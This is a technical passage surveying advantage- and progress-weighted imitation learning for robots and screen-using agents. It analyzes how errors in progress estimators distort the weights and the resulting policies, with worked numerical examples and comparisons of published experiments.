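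Lowering the temperature $\eta$ makes the policy wait less often at the shirt's hem, where the data contain ten closings and nine waits. Plain cloning gives a 47% chance of waiting. Suppose closing the gripper has an advantage 0.04 higher than waiting. At $\eta = 0.04$, a closing gets 2.7 times the weight of a wait, and the policy waits 25% of the time. At $\eta = 0.01$, a closing gets 55 times the weight of a wait, and the policy waits 1.6% of the time.

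Low temperatures also concentrate training on a few chunks. If the raw gains of the five shirt chunks serve as advantages and $\eta$ is 0.02, the sleeve fold gets 50% of the total weight, the recovery 30%, the work on the hem 11%, the stall 7% and the drop 2%. The effective sample size is 2.8 of 5 chunks, compared with 3.5 for RA-BC. Many implementations cap the weights for this reason.

Exponential weighting is older than AWR. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, fitted a robot controller to its own past actions, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. MARWIL, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, replaced the reward with an advantage and learned from a fixed dataset. AWR, which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced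 in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derived the weights from a limit on how far the learned policy can diverge from the one that collected the data, and estimated advantages from the returns that followed each recorded action.

Those advantages describe the policy that produced the data, so they go out of date as the new policy improves. AWAC (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) keeps the exponential weights but trains a critic to evaluate the current policy. The critic learns by bootstrapping: its target for one step is the reward plus its own prediction for the next. That prediction requires scoring actions the current policy would take, which may not appear in the data.

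Implicit Q-learning, by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), trains its critic without scoring actions that are absent from the data. It estimates the value of a state by expectile regression, a squared-error fit that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. This shifts the estimate toward the returns of the better actions in the data. If returns of 0 and 1 are equally common and the expectile is 0.7, the estimate is 0.7 instead of the mean, 0.5.

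All of these methods can give too much weight to lucky outcomes, because the exponential turns an unbiased advantage into a biased weight. Suppose a hasty grasp gains 0.04 half the time and loses 0.04 the other half. Its average gain is zero, but at a temperature of $\eta = 0.02$ its two possible weights are 7.4 and 0.14, which average 3.8. A safe grasp would have to gain 0.026 every time to get the same average weight. Training on single recorded outcomes therefore favors risky actions, especially at low temperatures.

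### When is a gain an advantage?

Suppose the only reward is 1 for success, and the estimator outputs the behavior policy's probability of success, $p(s)$. That probability is the value of the state. If a chunk $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, its advantage is

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(s') \mid s,a\,\big] - p(s)$$

A recording shows one outcome $s'$, so the gain $p(s') - p(s)$ is an unbiased one-sample estimate of the advantage. If operators finish 90% of episodes from a state with the shirt in hand and 80% from a state with the shirt on the floor, a chunk in which the operator drops the shirt has a gain of −0.10.

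An action's true advantage is its value minus the average value of the behavior policy's actions in the same state, so advantages average zero over those actions in every state. Ordinary progress gains instead average above zero, because most recorded chunks move the task forward. In Hugging Face's shirt data, the average gain was about +0.012 per one-second chunk.

Success probability is a poor signal for clean demonstrations, though. If every recorded episode succeeds, $p(s)$ is 1 everywhere and every advantage is zero. Time still separates good chunks from bad ones. If each second costs 1 and the behavior policy needs another $m(s)$ seconds on average, the value of the state is $-m(s)$. The one-sample advantage of a chunk that lasts $\Delta$ seconds is then

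$$m(s) - m(s') - \Delta$$

which is the number of seconds the chunk saved. An estimator that outputs $1 - m(s)/M$, with the same $M$ for every episode, gives the same answer after a change of units: multiply the gain by $M$ and subtract $\Delta$.

Elapsed time as a fraction of the episode doesn't work as a measure of progress, because in an episode of $T$ seconds the fraction $t/T$ rises by $\Delta/T$ in every chunk, whatever the operator does. The three kinds of gain give very different values for the five seconds of shirt folding. The last column assumes that a clean fold takes the average operator 60 seconds and that every operator picks up a dropped shirt in one second.

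| Chunk | Gain in work done | Gain in elapsed time | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advance | +0.04 | +0.017 | +1.4 |
| 2. Slow advance | +0.01 | +0.017 | −0.4 |
| 3. Stall | 0.00 | +0.017 | −1.0 |
| 4. Drop | −0.03 | +0.017 | −2.0 |
| 5. Recovery | +0.03 | +0.017 | 0.0 |

The recovery makes a large gain in work done but saves no time, because the value of the dropped-shirt state already includes the expected pickup. The drop therefore takes the whole penalty, and the recovery gets ordinary weight. It would get extra weight only if this operator recovered faster than others usually do. The slow work on the hem loses 0.4 seconds because the average operator is assumed to be faster there. If everyone needed a full second for it, its advantage would be zero, and careful work would no longer be mistaken for hesitation.

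An estimator trained on elapsed time predicts the average label of similar-looking frames. Its output may fall after a shirt is dropped, because a shirt on the floor probably looks like the earlier parts of other recordings. But the average still depends on how long each episode took before the frame. A state 30 seconds from the end gets a label of 0.5 in a 60-second episode and 0.75 in a 120-second one, although the work ahead is the same. Measuring the time remaining on a fixed scale avoids this problem.

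### The gains in an episode always add up

Some methods use gains as rewards and train a value function on them. Without a discount, the rewards of an episode with progress values $\phi_0, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_T$ add up to

$$(\phi_1 - \phi_0) + (\phi_2 - \phi_1) + \dots + (\phi_T - \phi_{T-1}) = \phi_T - \phi_0$$

Adding up the progress gains in an episode cancels every intermediate value. An operator who folds a shirt in 60 seconds without dropping it and one who takes two minutes and drops it three times both go from 0 to 1, so both episodes have a total reward of 1. The total can therefore separate successes from failures but can't rank successful episodes by quality.

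A value function trained on these totals removes the progress signal altogether. The value of a state is the expected final progress minus the current progress, so the advantage of a chunk becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_T \mid s'] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_T \mid s]$$

If every demonstration ends at a progress of 1, this is zero for every chunk. A method that uses the gain directly, without a value function, avoids the cancellation because it ignores everything after the chunk.

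A discount breaks the tie between successful episodes by weighting early progress more heavily. With a discount of 0.99 per second, a steady 60-second episode has a total of 0.75 and a steady 120-second one 0.58. But the discount has little effect on a short detour. A 0.03 drop in progress, followed a second later by a full recovery, changes the total by only −0.0003. Subtracting a fixed penalty per second works more directly, because the detour then lowers the total in proportion to the time it wasted.

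Subtracting a state baseline has a different effect. If $b(s)$ is the average gain in a state, the weight becomes

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{g - b(s)}{\eta}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{g}{\eta}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{b(s)}{\eta}\right)$$

The second factor is the same for every action in the state, so it doesn't change the ideal policy, but it does matter for a network with limited capacity. In the earlier example of quick and careful work, with gains of 0.02 and 0.004, exponential weights at $\eta = 0.02$ give the careful half 31% of the total, as RA-BC did. With the baseline, each half gets 50%. Subtracting a single constant from all gains can't do this, because it scales every weight equally.

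### Learning from failures and segments

Failed episodes end with low progress, so including them makes the totals informative. *PROGRESSOR*, by Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), includes a real-robot experiment with failed demonstrations mixed into the data. Its estimator predicts a distribution over progress from the first, current and goal images, which also gives a measure of its uncertainty. The researchers trained it on first-person kitchen videos and, without adapting it to the robot's tasks, used its rewards to weight behavior cloning on the robot data. They report better policies than with other visual rewards. Because the weights came from a reward without a value function, this was reward-weighted regression, an older method related to AWR.

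*OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a value function on progress rewards. It cuts each recording wherever the gripper opens or closes and treats each segment as a small task, such as reaching or grasping. Progress rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a completed segment and stays at 0 throughout a failed one. Every segment of a successful recording counts as completed. For failed recordings, a vision-language model classifies each segment as completed or failed from its first, middle and last frames. Each step's reward is its gain in progress minus a time penalty of 0.01, with a further bonus or penalty at the end of the segment.

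The progress part of this reward measures progress by elapsed time. It is the same at every step of a completed segment, so a fumble earns as much as a clean movement. A failed grasp that the operator later corrects also counts as a completed segment if the episode succeeds. The rewards do penalize time and distinguish completed segments from failed ones, and the value function can spread that information to individual steps by comparing similar states across recordings.

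OGPO estimates a chunk's advantage from several steps of reward plus the change in value, then normalizes it and clips it at 3. The weight is the exponential of the clipped advantage, capped at 20. Successful demonstrations also contribute an ordinary cloning loss, so even their low-advantage steps keep some influence.

On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each, OGPO raised the success rate of a policy trained on a few demonstrations from 77.1% to 97.1%. Plain cloning on the full dataset reached 96.85%. Some of OGPO's 20-point gain may come from extra data rather than the weighting, because it's unclear how much more data OGPO used after the few-demonstration stage. In a closer comparison, two policies based on π0 were trained for 3,000 steps each, one with OGPO and one with plain cloning. OGPO reached 93.6% on the Spatial suite and 92.3% on the Goal suite, 13.6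 and 11.1 points above cloning. The training data may still have differed, because OGPO can learn from failed recordings, which cloning leaves out.

The result depends heavily on how the two losses are mixed. The 92.3% success rate on the Goal suite came from a mix of 40% cloning loss and 60% weighted loss. Success fell to 83.2% when Gao and colleagues lowered the cloning share to 20%, and to 82.5% when they raised it to 60%. Plain cloning scored about 81% on this suite, so shifting the mix by 20 percentage points in either direction removes most of the advantage.

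Gao and colleagues also tested directly whether the robot could recover from errors, which few of the weighting experiments do. They reversed the gripper's commands for 20 steps mid-run, so that it opened when it should have closed and vice versa. The OGPO policy still succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a policy cloned from the full data. When the camera moved, the OGPO policy did slightly worse than the cloned one, at 61.5% against 62.8%.

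### Counting the chunks that remain

Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *PF-RL*, use the time remaining, measured in action chunks. Their model places the current image and the goal image in a 32-dimensional space and trains the distance between them to equal the number of chunks left. The value $V$ is minus that distance, and the advantage of a chunk is

$$A_t = V(o_{t+H}) - V(o_t) - 1$$

where $H$ is the number of actions in a chunk. A chunk that brings the task one chunk closer to the end has an advantage of 0. One that does two chunks' worth of work gets +1, and a stall gets −1.

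Qing and colleagues use a temperature of 0.5 in simulation, which gives a stalled chunk a weight of 0.14 and a doubly productive chunk a weight of 7.4. On real robots they use 1.5 to make the updates more cautious, which changes the weights to 0.51 and 1.9.

The labels for the time remaining come from the recording, and they fall by exactly one per chunk even while the operator hovers. If the model fit them perfectly, every advantage would be zero. The advantages are useful because the model sees similar states in several recordings and predicts an average, so a chunk gets a positive or negative advantage when it does better or worse than that average. This requires enough overlapping recordings. Qing and colleagues used 30 demonstrations per task on LIBERO, 200 for real clothes folding and 100 for each of the other real tasks.

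The averaging seems to work to some extent. Qing and colleagues labeled segments of real robot runs as progress, stagnation or regression, with ten of each for four tasks. In every task, the median advantage was highest for progress, lower for stagnation and lowest for regression. Some progress segments still had advantages near or below zero, which is correct if they were slower than usual.

The evidence that these weights improve an offline policy is thin. PF-RL trains the policy offline, then online as the robot collects new experience. After the offline stage alone, success on LIBERO averaged 81.7%. Qing and colleagues trained a baseline by plain behavior cloning on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps, but they tabulate its success only after its own online stage.

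In a direct comparison on real robots, with 20 rollouts per policy, offline PF-RL folded clothes in 80% of rollouts and the π0.5 baseline in 75%, a difference of one rollout. On plate stacking, PF-RL succeeded in 85% and the baseline in 70%, a difference of three. Two policies that both succeed about 78% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a third of such comparisons. After two rounds of new experience, with a person taking over when needed, PF-RL reached 95% on both tasks, so most of the improvement came after the offline stage.

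### A weak baseline and a modest claim

Fei, Wang and colleagues designed SRPO mainly for online learning, but they used AWR for their real-robot experiment because letting a robot explore was risky and slow. In Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), *SRPO*, progress comes from V-JEPA 2, a video model trained on large amounts of unlabelled footage. A partial recording has high progress if its encoding lies close to the encodings of successful recordings. The advantage is the change in this score from one step to the next, standardized over the whole dataset:

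$$A_{i,t} = \frac{D_{i,t} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $D_{i,t}$ is the change in estimated progress at step $t$ of recording $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the changes. Subtracting $\mu$ makes the average zero over the dataset but not in each state, so the result is still a progress gain rather than an advantage. In the exponential weight, subtracting $\mu$ multiplies every weight by the same constant, and dividing by $\sigma$ rescales the temperature. A careful insertion therefore still gets less weight than a quick reach, as it would without a baseline.

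Fei and colleagues compared AWR with plain cloning on five tasks: putting an apple or a pear on a plate, folding towels, cleaning a whiteboard and picking out a playing card. They report average gains of 66.8% for π0 and 86.7% for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. These are most likely relative increases, because a rise of 86.7 percentage points would mean the cloned policy succeeded at most 13.3% of the time. Without trial counts, it's hard to know how precise these figures are. The gains are much larger than most of the weighting effects in the experiments with strong baselines, so the cloned policies may have left a lot of room for improvement.

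ProgVLA, a small policy of about 0.1 billion parameters, has a more conventional offline-learning design. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ProgVLA*, train it only on successful demonstrations, with a target based on the steps remaining:

$$r_t = \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{T - t}{500}\right)$$

The scale is fixed, so the target doesn't depend on how long the episode has already lasted. One network, $\hat{Q}$, predicts the target from the observation and the recorded action. A second network, $\hat{V}$, predicts it from the observation alone, with an expectile of 0.8. The difference $\hat{Q} - \hat{V}$ is the advantage, and the weight is $\exp\big((\hat{Q} - \hat{V})/0.5\big)$, capped at 20.

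This difference is a poor measure of an action's quality. The training data rarely contain two actions from the same state, because almost every observation occurs once, with one recorded action. Kim and colleagues call the advantage "weakly identified" and describe it as a way to emphasize certain phases of the task, explicitly declining to claim a stronger offline-reinforcement-learning interpretation. If the action adds no information, $\hat{Q}$ is roughly an average and $\hat{V}$ lies above it, so the weight is lowest where the time remaining is hardest to predict, which may well be at the difficult moments.

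The weights also vary less than the formula suggests. Both predictions should lie between 0 and 1, so the weight can't exceed about 7.4, and the cap of 20 never applies. To double a chunk's weight, the recorded action would have to put the task about 173 steps closer to the end than $\hat{V}$ predicts. A second factor rises from 0.5 to 1 with the predicted chance that the task is near completion, and only about the last 17 steps are labeled as near completion. Much of the reweighting may therefore come from doubling the influence of the final steps.

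When Kim and colleagues removed the progress networks, along with their losses and the weights, success on LIBERO fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Each figure comes from one training run, and their results varied by one to two points between runs. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the extra losses, which could have improved the policy's internal features on their own.

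### Giving the policy an advantage label

One can leave the loss unchanged and give the policy an extra input that indicates how good each recorded chunk was, such as the words "advantage: positive" or "advantage: negative". During training, the policy clones all chunks with equal weight. When the robot runs, the input is always positive.

Bayes' rule gives the policy that this produces in the ideal case:

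$$\pi(a \mid s, +) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(+ \mid s,a)}{P(+ \mid s)}$$

This is the target of weighted cloning with a weight of $P(+ \mid s,a)$, so it equals the policy learned after deleting the negative chunks. In practice, though, the network still trains on those chunks. It learns from them what shirts look like and how the arms move, and they provide a contrast with the positive chunks that deletion would remove.

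The robot can also increase the label's influence at run time. Suppose 90% of the closings at the hem and 20% of the waits have a positive label. A policy given the positive label then waits 17% of the time. Squaring the ratio in the formula lowers that to 4%, and the robot can do this approximately without retraining. With weighted cloning, a similar change would require retraining with a new temperature.

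Physical Intelligence (2025) uses this approach in *π\*0.6*, a model that learns from demonstrations, its own runs and human corrections. Its value function predicts the steps remaining until success, with a large penalty for failure. A chunk gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and human corrections always get one. The company reports that the full method more than doubled throughput on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. In its own comparison on laundry, labels gave higher throughput than AWR, which produced slower policies. Because the full method repeatedly collects new experience, its gains don't show what the labels would achieve on demonstrations alone.

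χ₀, the clothes-handling system whose estimator compares two images directly, applies the same idea with what its developers call stage advantage. The estimator also receives the current stage of the task, so it judges a movement against the goal of that stage. A threshold on the predicted progress then turns the result into a label for the policy. This is a gain by the zero-average test, since nothing subtracts the usual progress in the same state. The threshold acts as a constant baseline instead.

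The developers acknowledge that their training labels assume steady progress. If an operator hovers for two seconds mid-stage, the label counts those seconds as progress. The estimator has to correct this by averaging over other recordings, as PF-RL's does. Splitting the task into stages limits how far such errors can spread, but it doesn't help with a stall inside a stage.

### Agents that use screens

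The same mathematics applies to agents that operate phones and computers, where the observation is a screenshot and the action is a tap or typed text. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early example, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Android tasks. One of its value functions predicts the probability of success from the current step, so a gain in its output really is an advantage. *DigiRL* combined these changes in output with the final outcome of the episode, giving the outcome more influence on later steps.

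DigiRL filters steps instead of weighting them, cloning only those whose advantage exceeds $1/H$, where $H$ is the maximum number of steps in an episode. With a limit of ten steps, an action must raise the estimated chance of success by about ten percentage points to be cloned. Success on the Android tasks rose from 17.7% with supervised training to 67.2% with DigiRL. The method first learns from recorded data and then continues on live devices, so the increase comes from both stages.

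Little later work seems to filter or weight recorded computer-use demonstrations by predicted progress, and the closest studies use related signals differently. *Digi-Q*, by Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), learns a critic entirely from recorded interactions. The agent then imitates the best of several actions that it proposes, so the critic has to evaluate actions that nobody recorded. *ProgRM*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), predicts task completion at each step, but uses the predictions as rewards for an agent that is learning online. It avoids assuming steady progress by finding key steps from sequences that successful recordings share.

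Recorded screen tasks might suit progress weighting better than robot video in some ways. Progress in a ten-step task rises by about 0.1 per step, roughly six times the gain from one second of a 60-second fold, so the same estimator noise would matter less. Screens also repeat almost exactly between recordings, which makes it easier to compare different actions from the same state. But an action that changes nothing visible, such as copying text, can be essential to the next step, and an estimator comparing screenshots from before and after would score it as a stall.

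## How estimator errors enter the policy when nothing is explored

A progress estimator's errors affect the policy only through the weights. Some errors cancel and others grow, depending on the weighting rule and on whether the error favors one action over another in the same state. Because the data is fixed, the policy never tries the actions that the estimator underrates during training, so nothing corrects their weights.

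### Errors that cancel and errors that grow

Suppose the predicted gain is the true advantage plus an error, $A(s,a) + \varepsilon(s,a)$. With exponential weights, the ideal policy becomes

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

If the estimator's error is the same for every action in a state, it cancels, just as a state baseline does. If the errors of two actions differ by $\delta$, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of $\exp(\delta/\eta)$. At a temperature $\eta$ of 0.01, a difference of 0.01 changes the ratio 2.7-fold, and a difference of 0.05 changes it 148-fold.

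For example, suppose a gripper holds a shirt by a loose corner. In 30% of the recordings the operator backs off to get a better grip, and in 70% the operator pushes on. Backing off is the better action, with a true advantage 0.02 higher. But letting go of the shirt looks like a setback, so the estimator predicts a gain of −0.02 for backing off and +0.01 for pushing on. At a temperature of 0.01, the policy backs off with a probability of

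$$\frac{0.3\,e^{-2}}{0.3\,e^{-2} + 0.7\,e^{1}} = \frac{0.041}{1.943} \approx 2\%$$

With the true advantages, it would back off 76% of the time. The temperature amplifies correct and incorrect scores alike:

| Temperature | Backs off, true advantages | Backs off, predicted gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 39% | 19% |
| 0.02 | 54% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 76% | 2% |

RA-BC gives negative gains a weight of zero, so the probability of backing off falls to zero. If the predictions had random noise with a typical error of 0.016, about one regrasp in nine would get a positive gain by chance, and the policy would back off about 4% of the time.

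An error shared by both actions also matters under RA-BC, because the rule's thresholds stay fixed when the gains shift. The table below uses the mean and standard deviation from the five seconds of shirt folding, and $\kappa = 0.01$.

| Error added to both gains | Weight for backing off | Weight for pushing on | Policy backs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0 | 0 | Undetermined |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
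| +0.03 | 0.50 | 1 | 18% |
| +0.04 | 1 | 1 | 30% |

Exponential weights give 2% in all four cases, but RA-BC limits the effect of large positive errors better because its weights cannot exceed 1. If SARM's stage network wrongly predicts a later stage and adds 0.10 to a gain, an uncapped exponential weight at a temperature of 0.01 grows 22,000-fold.

Actions taken from the same state often share an error because they have the same starting frame, and misreading it shifts all their gains equally. Misreading an end frame affects only the actions that lead to it. If the estimator always fails to detect dropped shirts, exponential weighting gives drops too much weight, but the error cancels among the different ways of picking the shirt up because they all start from the same misread frame. A filter that keeps only positive gains can remove every pickup, since picking the shirt up may register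 as no progress.

The cancellation is exact only for the ideal policy. In practice, a shared error of +0.03 at a temperature of 0.01 makes a state count 20 times as much in training. Two images of nearly the same state can also have different errors.

### What each error would teach the policy

The likely behaviors in this table follow from the weighting formulas. Hardly any experiments trace a policy's bad behavior to a specific estimator error.

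| Error | Effect on the weights | Likely behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time mistaken for progress | Stalls count as work | Hovering, as in plain cloning |
| Unfinished scene mistaken for a finished one | Chunks leading to the look-alike scene gain weight | Putting away an unfolded shirt |
| Arm or cloth hides the object | Chunks that end with the object hidden lose weight | Reluctance to reach in, early withdrawal |
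| Necessary step undoes visible progress | Regrasps and adjustments lose weight | Pushing on with a bad grip |
| Haste mistaken for quality | Careful work and checking lose weight | Folding before the shirt is flat |

Models confused time with progress before progress estimation was used in robotics. *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (2023) reports that models trained on the datasets of the time failed to extract useful information from the images alone. The same kinds of model outperformed a frame-counting baseline on synthetic videos of a progress bar filling at varying speeds, so the problem was mainly the data.

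An estimator's errors may go unnoticed if it is tested only on successful robot recordings. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of its reward model only to predict elapsed time as a fraction of the recording. The predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with time in successful videos, but a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the correct order of failed, mediocre and successful runs. Training on comparisons between recordings, including failed ones, raised the rank correlation to 0.64.

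Elapsed-time labels can count useless motion as progress. In an airplane-assembly recording from Cao and colleagues, a screw slips from the gripper, and the robot then spends 19 seconds picking up a drill, taking it to the empty hole, putting it back and returning to the screw. The whole screw-insertion step lasts 37 seconds, so elapsed-time labels would assign about half of the step's progress to those 19 seconds. The labels that Cao and colleagues built from human annotations assign no progress to them.

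ReWiND, the time-trained estimator that Chen and colleagues compared with SARM, wrongly scored scenes that resembled successful ones. In one failed run, the robot had almost finished folding a shirt, crumpled it, and then placed it in the corner where folded shirts go. ReWiND gave this ending a high score, but SARM did not. Curated demonstrations rarely contain such endings, so this error is a greater risk when the data include the robot's own runs. Grana, the estimator from Cao and colleagues, assumes that finished subtasks stay finished, so it could keep giving credit for a wing that the robot knocks loose while inserting a screw.

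Some conditions affect only the quality of the estimator's images. When Chen and colleagues varied image brightness by up to 0.3, SARM's squared error rose from 0.009 to 0.015, and it classified 32 of 36 rollouts correctly instead of 35. Images can also leave out relevant conditions. Liang and colleagues note that their model has no access to contact forces or grasp stability until the consequences become visible. A weak grip can therefore get full credit, while the later chunk in which the object slips is penalized, even if the operator moved well in that chunk.

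Progress weighting can favor haste for a similar reason. If an operator starts folding a shirt that isn't quite flat, measured progress rises immediately, while the resulting problems appear several chunks later. The weighting thresholds can strengthen this bias. In the airplane task, Cao and colleagues give a human action full weight only if its pace would finish the assembly within 86 seconds, although the task takes three to five minutes. Most ordinary progress gets half weight, so the rule favors short bursts of fast progress.

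### An estimator that has memorized the clock

Suppose an estimator trains on elapsed-time labels, memorizes them, and then scores the same recordings. In an episode of length $T_i$, every chunk of length $\Delta$ then has the same predicted gain as in the labels, $\Delta/T_i$, whatever the operator does. Take a dataset of three episodes, cut into chunks of 0.83 seconds and weighted by RA-BC with $\kappa$ at 0.01:

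| Episode length | Gain of every chunk | Weight of every chunk | Share of data | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0.0139 | 1.00 | 14% | 29% |
| 120 s | 0.0069 | 0.57 | 29% | 33% |
| 240 s | 0.0035 | 0.33 | 57% | 38% |

A stall in the 60-second episode gets three times the weight of the best movement in the 240-second one. No gain is negative, so setbacks never get a weight of zero. The weights only rank episodes by duration. Mao and colleagues' correction, which multiplies each gain by the episode length $T_i$, would remove even this ranking, because it makes all gains equal and turns the method into plain behavior cloning.

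This estimator matches its own labels perfectly. The policy may also improve, because slow episodes tend to contain more stalls, and the simple two-minute filter already did much better than plain cloning on flattened shirts. A better policy therefore does not prove that the estimator recognizes progress.

Partial memorization is probably more common. If a share $m$ of the prediction comes from memorized time and the rest from true progress, the one-second drop in a 60-second shirt episode gets a gain of

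$$0.0167\,m - 0.03\,(1-m)$$

Once $m$ exceeds 64%, this is positive and RA-BC keeps the drop, although the estimator still scores it lower than the sleeve fold.

Memorization is much less of a concern when the estimator scores recordings it was not trained on. Chen and colleagues trained SARM for only two passes over at most 700 annotated episodes, then applied it to a 200-hour dataset and used no annotations to train the policy. Cao and colleagues also scored unseen recordings in their policy experiments. On new recordings, an estimator can still predict time instead of progress, but it has to infer the time from the images, so it gives similar predictions for similar images from different episodes.

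### States with nothing left to copy

If every operator backs off and regrasps at the loose corner, and the estimator predicts −0.02 each time, RA-BC gives all the chunks from that state a weight of zero. Any action there then fits the training data equally well, as at ARM's towel edge, and the policy relies on what it learned from similar images.

The most similar images with positive weights probably show the gripper with a slightly better hold on the shirt, where operators continue. The policy may therefore continue with the worse hold too, although no operator did. A policy that starts from a pretrained model may instead do what it learned in pretraining, which could be better or worse.

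Exponential weights handle this case better. All the operators took the same action, so the error cancels and the ideal policy still backs off. But these chunks have only 14% of the weight of a chunk with zero gain, so a real network may learn the action poorly.

*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes DART, which disturbs the expert's actions during recording so that the demonstrations include states reached after an error. A progress filter can undo part of this coverage by removing the corrective actions. Strictly positive weights, such as those in *TOPReward*, keep some training signal in every recorded state, but they also keep some real mistakes.

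### The same errors in online learning

In online reinforcement learning, exploration tends to lead the policy to actions that the estimator scores too highly. Liang and colleagues used online learning to improve a pretrained robot policy that started at a 20% success rate. It reached 85% with rewards from their model, Robometer, and 55% with rewards from RoboReward, another general-purpose reward model. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the run too early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. The reward models also determined when a run or stage was complete, so their errors affected training through both the rewards and the stopping points.

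These errors did more harm than a few wrong weights would, but they were easier to notice. The estimator is obviously wrong, for example, when it predicts maximum progress for a run with the wrong object in the gripper.

*Dream to Remember* (2026) describes a related problem in training inside a world model, a learned simulator of the robot's surroundings. The optimization may find inputs that the model rewards but that don't work on the real robot. The method therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the original policy's actions, and drops the penalty when rewards come from the real environment.

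Weighted cloning is similarly restrained, because its ideal policy is limited to recorded actions. This limit gives less protection when the estimator overrates a rare recorded action. Suppose an action makes up 1% of the data in some state and the estimator overrates it by 0.04 relative to the others. Exponential weights at a temperature of 0.01 then raise its share to 36%. A filter that wrongly removes all the alternatives raises it to 100%.

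Liang and colleagues also tested RoboReward offline, using implicit Q-learning on a mix of expert and noisy demonstrations for two tasks. RoboReward gave high scores to many poor recordings, and the resulting policies performed about as well as those trained with a reward only for success. Robometer's success rate averaged 2.4 times that of the best alternative. RoboReward's errors seem to have kept the policy from improving on the baseline, but not to have made it much worse. The online and offline results are only loosely comparable because the tasks were different.

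An offline error is harder to notice because the usual validation loss can favor the wrong policy. In the regrasp example, suppose a held-out dataset has the same 30% of regrasps and the same estimator weights it at a temperature of 0.01. Three policies would have these average negative log-likelihoods:

| Policy | Backs off | Validation loss with the estimator's weights | Plain validation loss |
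|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with true advantages | 76% | 1.40 | 1.08 |
| Plain cloning | 30% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Trained with predicted gains | 2% | 0.10 | 1.18 |

The best policy has the highest weighted loss, 14 times that of the worst one. Removing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the plain loss is lowest for the policy that copies the demonstrators most faithfully. It is nearly the same for the policy that improved on them and the one that got worse.

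Training loss can mislead in the same way. In the T-shirt experiments by Chen and colleagues, RA-BC ended with a lower training loss than plain cloning even when it used ReWiND's weights. But the policy trained with those weights folded a flattened shirt in 6 of 12 trials, no better than plain cloning on the short episodes, which succeeded in 7 of 12.

### Changing the estimator and keeping the rule

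That ReWiND policy comes from the most direct test of how estimator quality affects progress weighting. Chen and colleagues trained two policies with RA-BC on the same 200 hours of data and changed only the estimator.

| Start | Training steps | RA-BC with ReWiND | RA-BC with SARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened | 20,000 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Flattened | 40,000 | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Crumpled | 20,000 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
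| Crumpled | 40,000 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

After 40,000 steps, the ReWiND policy succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the SARM policy in 18. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the two policies were equally good. The evidence is weaker for either starting position alone. The results come from one training run per estimator, so some of the gap could be variation between runs.

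ReWiND was the weaker estimator. Its squared error on demonstrations was 0.019, compared with 0.009 for SARM, and it sorted 27 of 36 rollouts correctly, while SARM sorted 35. Its predictions also jumped during smooth human demonstrations. RA-BC removes a chunk that ends on a brief downward spike and gives full weight to a chunk that starts on one. The lower success rate may therefore come from noise as much as from the elapsed-time labels. The two estimators also differ in architecture, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

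Even so, weighting with ReWiND did better than plain cloning, which succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials on the same data. A mediocre estimator can apparently help when the demonstrations contain enough wasted time. It can also do harm when small differences matter. In Wang and colleagues' peg-insertion experiment, sampling by SARM's scores produced a worse policy than plain cloning did.

Cao and colleagues compared estimators in two kinds of policy training. Within each comparison, they used the same data and the same rule for converting progress into weights or rewards. For weighted cloning, they trained a policy on 20 demonstrations each of assembling a model airplane and a model car. They then collected 12 more recordings per task with DAgger, a method in which an expert provides corrections at states the policy reaches. They tested each retrained policy 12 times.

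| Weights | Airplane | Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| SARM2 | 33% | 42% |
| Grana | 58% | 58% |

Grana's progress error was 43% lower than SARM2's on the airplane task and 32% lower on the car task. SARM2, a multi-task successor to SARM, had the lowest error of the competing estimators. Policies trained with lower-error estimators succeeded more often, but the evidence is weak. Grana's policy had three more successes than SARM2's on the airplane and two more on the car, and two equally good policies would differ by at least three successes in about 40% of such comparisons.

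The same rule can also affect estimators differently. Cao and colleagues set their thresholds from human-annotated progress curves and applied them to the change in progress between adjacent video frames, which is tiny. An estimator whose output jitters more crosses these thresholds more often, so it may keep a different share of the actions. SARM2 might therefore have done better with thresholds chosen for its own predictions. As with WARP-BC, the share of actions kept could explain part of the difference.

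A second round compared weighted and unweighted cloning on 12 new recordings, all of successful runs, so the final outcomes gave no information about which actions were good. Weighting with Grana raised success from 50% to 75% on the airplane and from 42% to 67% on the car. Each difference is again three successes, but both agree with the first round.

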